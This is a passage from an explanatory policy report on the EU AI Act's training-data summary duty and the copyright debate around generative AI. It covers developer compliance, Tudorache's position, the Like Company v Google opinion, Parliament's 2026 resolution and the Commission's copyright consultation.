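The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. For most of that year the largest developers published very little. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summaries for the new models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, although OpenAI and Google had described their data very briefly in other documents.

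Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed the five summaries they could assess in March. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. The researchers argue that if small teams can write a good summary, well-funded companies can too. Their argument is convincing about effort, but a developer that trains on openly available data also has less reason to worry about exposing secrets or being sued, which were the industry's main concerns in 2023.

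The number of summaries rose sharply around the start of enforcement. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, includes two of the three researchers who did the March review. Its later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and identifies 46 models that appear to lack one. The prospect of fines most likely explains much of the increase, since the duty had not changed.

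Many of the summaries contain little that an outsider could check. In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so nobody can look up which pages they took. Mistral did not identify its crawlers. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did.

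The lab has graded 64 summaries for transparency and usefulness. One summary from Pleias, a small developer of open models, received an A+ on both, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The grades depend on the lab's own view of what a good summary should contain, and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, so both are much easier to dispute than the absence of domain lists.

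A provider that publishes no summary can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission took its first regulatory step under the Act in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating whether companies comply with the summary duty. There is no sign yet that any company has been fined over a summary.

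Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has fulfilled its copyright duties, but should not assess the training data work by work. It would not decide whether a company was allowed to copy a particular novel, though it could penalise the company for leaving out the domain list. The Commission has opened one complaint tool for problems with AI systems and another channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models. Neither clearly suits a novelist who thinks the summary of a model's training data is incomplete.

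## Where does Tudorache stand in the copyright debate, and how has his approach fared?

Tudorache has said very little in public about copyright since the December 2023 deal. The interview *Dragos Tudorache* (4 March 2024), on Maldonado's podcast *Masters of Privacy*, included a question about how and why the AI Act overlaps with copyright law, but the published description does not give his answer.

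Eight days later Parliament debated the final text. Tudorache spoke twice and did not mention copyright, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024). He said AI would force Europe to rethink education, labour markets and warfare, and he listed the next tasks as implementation, cooperation with other countries and promoting the European model abroad. In closing he asked whether Parliament had found the right balance between protection and innovation, and answered "absolutely, yes". He was referring to the whole Act, so this is only weak evidence of his view on copyright, but he passed up a natural opportunity to say that the law left creators' problems unsolved.

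In that debate, Benifei said in Italian that the Act put an end to the use of copyrighted content without safeguards for its owners, and that the economic value of creative work deserved protection. His claim goes further than the law, which does not provide for payment, and nothing suggests that Tudorache made the same claim. Voss asked for better access to high-quality training data and did not mention copyright.

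After the vote, Tudorache told Euronews that the negotiators had wanted technology-neutral duties, and that transparency duties "will stay relevant, no matter how complex the algorithms will become". He was not talking about copyright, but the training-data summary is one of these duties, and it already leaves out some of the material chatbots use. Many chatbots now answer questions by searching the web and using the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The Brussels think tank Bruegel points out in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) that the Act's copyright provisions cover only training data, not what a model retrieves afterwards.

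Tudorache gave another long interview after he left Parliament, CSIS's *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*. Its listed topics are the Act's timetable, innovation, the AI Office and energy. He does not appear to have made any public statement on copyright in English in 2025 or 2026, though he may have in Romanian.

His position must therefore mostly be inferred. The only reason he is known to have given for the copyright duty, in May 2023, was that documentation would help creators seek redress. This suggests that he saw the Act as a source of information and left the question of who must be paid to copyright law. The text he negotiated fits this reading, since it imposes no fee or duty to obtain a licence and relies on the existing opt-out.

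It is unknown whether Tudorache thinks copyright law itself should change. He may have been content with the text and data mining exception, or thought the AI Act was the wrong law for revisiting it.

### The case for disclosure without permission

The best argument for this approach is that the AI Act lets creators find out about the use of their work, while copyright law determines whether that use was legal. Developers can copy lawfully accessible works without finding millions of owners, while creators who object can opt out, check the summary and sue if a developer ignored them.

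Biga (2026), of Krakow University of Economics, defends the opt-out on similar grounds in *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded brief for the Lisbon Council think tank. He argues that the opt-out spares developers from licensing every item while leaving owners some control, and that copyright continues to protect creators against output that copies their work. But he says that no rule can maximise both access to data and the direct benefits to its owners, and that the opt-out needs clear criteria and standardised machine-readable signals. Because Meta funded the research, his admission that the opt-out has weaknesses is more persuasive than his endorsement of it.

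The approach also assumes that the exception covers the training of generative models, a question the Court of Justice of the European Union may soon address.

### Like Company v Google

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news and information sites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini. The company says Google used its articles to train Gemini's models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the answers. The case is the first on generative AI to reach the Court.

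Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a solution to the judges, who are free to reject it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions because they are hypothetical, as there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. In his view, training also falls outside the special right that EU law gives press publishers, which covers only the "online use" of their publications.

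The Advocate General discussed training anyway, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he accepts that training involves copying protected works, which is why developers need an exception. He also rejects a narrower reading based on the three-step test, an international rule that allows exceptions only in special cases, and only if they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

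If the Court agrees with him, developers will keep the exception that Tudorache's compromise left in place. Disclosure will then be less useful to creators, because most of those who did not opt out will have no claim. Not everyone accepts this view of the law. A text from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, calls on governments to make clear that such exceptions do not apply to AI training.

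The case also gives some support to Tudorache's argument for disclosure. Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles, and a training-data summary is meant to help with this problem. But better evidence would not have been enough here, since Szpunar had a second reason for rejecting the questions. The disputed chatbot answers also date from June 2023 to May 2024, more than a year before any provider had to publish a summary.

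Szpunar was stricter about the chatbot's answers. Anyone may repeat facts, but a provider may infringe the publisher's right if its chatbot gets around a paywall to reach an article, or if the answer reproduces the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. A training-data summary would be of little use in such a dispute, because the chatbot retrieves the article only after training.

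Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain, which no competition authority has found. The objection also applies to the opt-out, because a publisher that depends on Google for its readers may not dare to refuse Google anything, even if the law allows it to.

The judges have begun deliberating. They had not yet given judgment when *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) discussed the opinion on 23 November.

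### The objections

Voss objects that a summary, by its nature, cannot show which content a company used, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *MEPs attempt to strike a new balance between AI and copyright* reports. He is right about individual works. However, the summaries are currently failing partly because companies leave out the lists of domains that the template requires. Owners of large websites could learn a good deal from those lists.

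Bruegel argues instead that even full transparency would not lead to payment, because developers would have to negotiate with millions of owners, and for many small websites the negotiation would cost more than the licence is worth. It adds that under collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates for many owners, that organisation would still have to track each use and decide what it is worth. Kopiosto, a Finnish copyright organisation that wants transparency, consent and fair payment, concedes in *Creative sector at a crossroads* that the large number of works makes direct licences difficult.

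This is a strong argument against expecting disclosure to create a market for licences, but a weaker one against Tudorache, who spoke of redress rather than a market. Still, redress is expensive too, and few people will sue a technology company over one photograph. Bruegel proposes widening the exception and focusing on what models produce, which is roughly the opposite of what Voss wants.

The most serious objection is probably that the opt-out does not work well. In October 2026, Creative Commons told the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) that no standard had been agreed and that existing tools such as robots.txt were not respected. It proposed a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. If the exception covers training, most creators' claims depend on the opt-out, so a better summary would be of limited help without a better opt-out.

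### What Parliament asked for in 2026

Voss led Parliament's next attempt. His draft report of June 2025 (European Parliament, 2025) called the AI Act's reference to the copyright directive "inadequate". After the committee vote, he said creators were entitled to "transparency, legal certainty, and fair compensation", according to the European Parliament's *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*.

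The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for an "itemised list" of every protected work a company trained on. It also calls for similar transparency about content that a chatbot retrieves later, which would close the gap in the 2024 Act. Members want EU copyright law to apply to every model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it. The full chamber adopted the resolution on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

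Parliament called for a licensing framework with fair remuneration. It also asked the Commission to examine whether companies could pay for past uses, though it opposed letting them buy a global licence for a flat fee. The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, would manage a list of opt-outs and could notify creators when a company used their work.

The resolution is not law, and only the Commission can propose the changes. Its wording is also more cautious than a summary of its demands suggests. The itemised list appears in the preamble, while the operative part refers to "source documentation" and to protecting trade secrets. The resolution requests an examination of whether payment for past uses is possible, but does not demand that companies pay for them.

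Parliament also softened one of Voss's main proposals. Under his draft, a company that failed to disclose its data would have faced an irrebuttable presumption of copyright infringement, even if it could prove that it had done nothing wrong. Under the adopted version, a court would presume only that the company had used the work, and the company could present evidence that it had not.

The resolution goes well beyond the 2023 approach but keeps disclosure, with Parliament calling transparency "an essential prerequisite" for a licensing market. Parliament mainly disagrees with the earlier approach about whether information is enough.

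### A photographer's picture

Suppose a large company scrapes a picture from a photographer's own small website and uses it to train an image generator. The table compares what she would learn and what the company would owe her under each set of rules. Little is known about the details of Voss's 2023 proposal, which the other negotiators rejected, so the first row follows from its basic idea.

| Rules | What she would learn | What the company would owe her |
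|---|---|---|
| Voss's 2023 proposal | That the company wanted her picture, because it would have to ask first | Whatever fee they agreed; nothing if she refused and it left the picture out |
| Parliament's June 2023 text | Probably the kinds of sources or datasets used, but not whether they included her picture | No fee; compensation only if the copying broke copyright law |
| Final AI Act | The largest websites scraped, probably not including hers | No fee; compensation only if the copying broke copyright law |
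| 2026 resolution, if it became law | That the company used this particular picture | A negotiated licence fee, and possibly payment for past use |

Under the final Act, if she did not opt out and Szpunar is right about the exception, the copying was probably legal and she has no claim. If she did opt out, she may have a good claim but no proof, because her website is too small to be on the list of domains. Bruegel regards leaving out small sites as a way to avoid the problem of licensing costs. It spares developers many negotiations, but the people who most need the information don't get it.

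The company could also have her picture even if she opted out on her own website. If she licensed it to a magazine, a crawler can collect it from the magazine's site, where the magazine controls the robots.txt file. An EU register that identified the picture itself, and not only the website, would help.

On paper, the 2026 resolution would give her the most. But it calls for an itemised list of everything protected by copyright, which Quintais argues no developer could compile. The presumption of use might help her more. She would point to her picture, and the company would have to show that it had not used it. Searching a dataset for one picture is far easier than identifying the owner of every picture in it. But the presumption would not settle whether the use was illegal, so she would still need an opt-out or a change in the exception.

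The fee might also disappoint her. If a company paid €100 million for a training set of two billion pictures, the average would be five cents per picture. These figures are invented, but at that scale it would make little sense for her and the company to negotiate individually.

### The Commission's consultation

The Commission opened a consultation on possible copyright measures in September 2026, with a deadline of 3 November. It covers AI, the piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate section on licensing and enforcement for generative AI. The Commission calls the initiative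 "potential" and has not committed itself to a new law.

It wants to improve creators' pay and also make protected content easier for AI companies to obtain. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a response to the consultation, argues that these aims conflict and that individual licensing cannot reconcile them. Licensing deals mostly go to the largest rightsholders, and even a well-functioning market could not cover most of the content used in training. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written for the Like Company case, similarly warns that Europe could end up with a licensing economy that is dominated by foreign multinationals and still fails to solve the problems of consent and revenue sharing.

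Open Future proposes that AI developers pay into a collective scheme tied to the training of their models. Depending on how the scheme distributed the money, the photographer might receive some without having to prove that a particular company copied her picture. This would add payment to Tudorache's approach, but not the duty to ask permission that the negotiators rejected in 2023. The Commission does not appear to have published the results of the consultation or a proposal for a new law.
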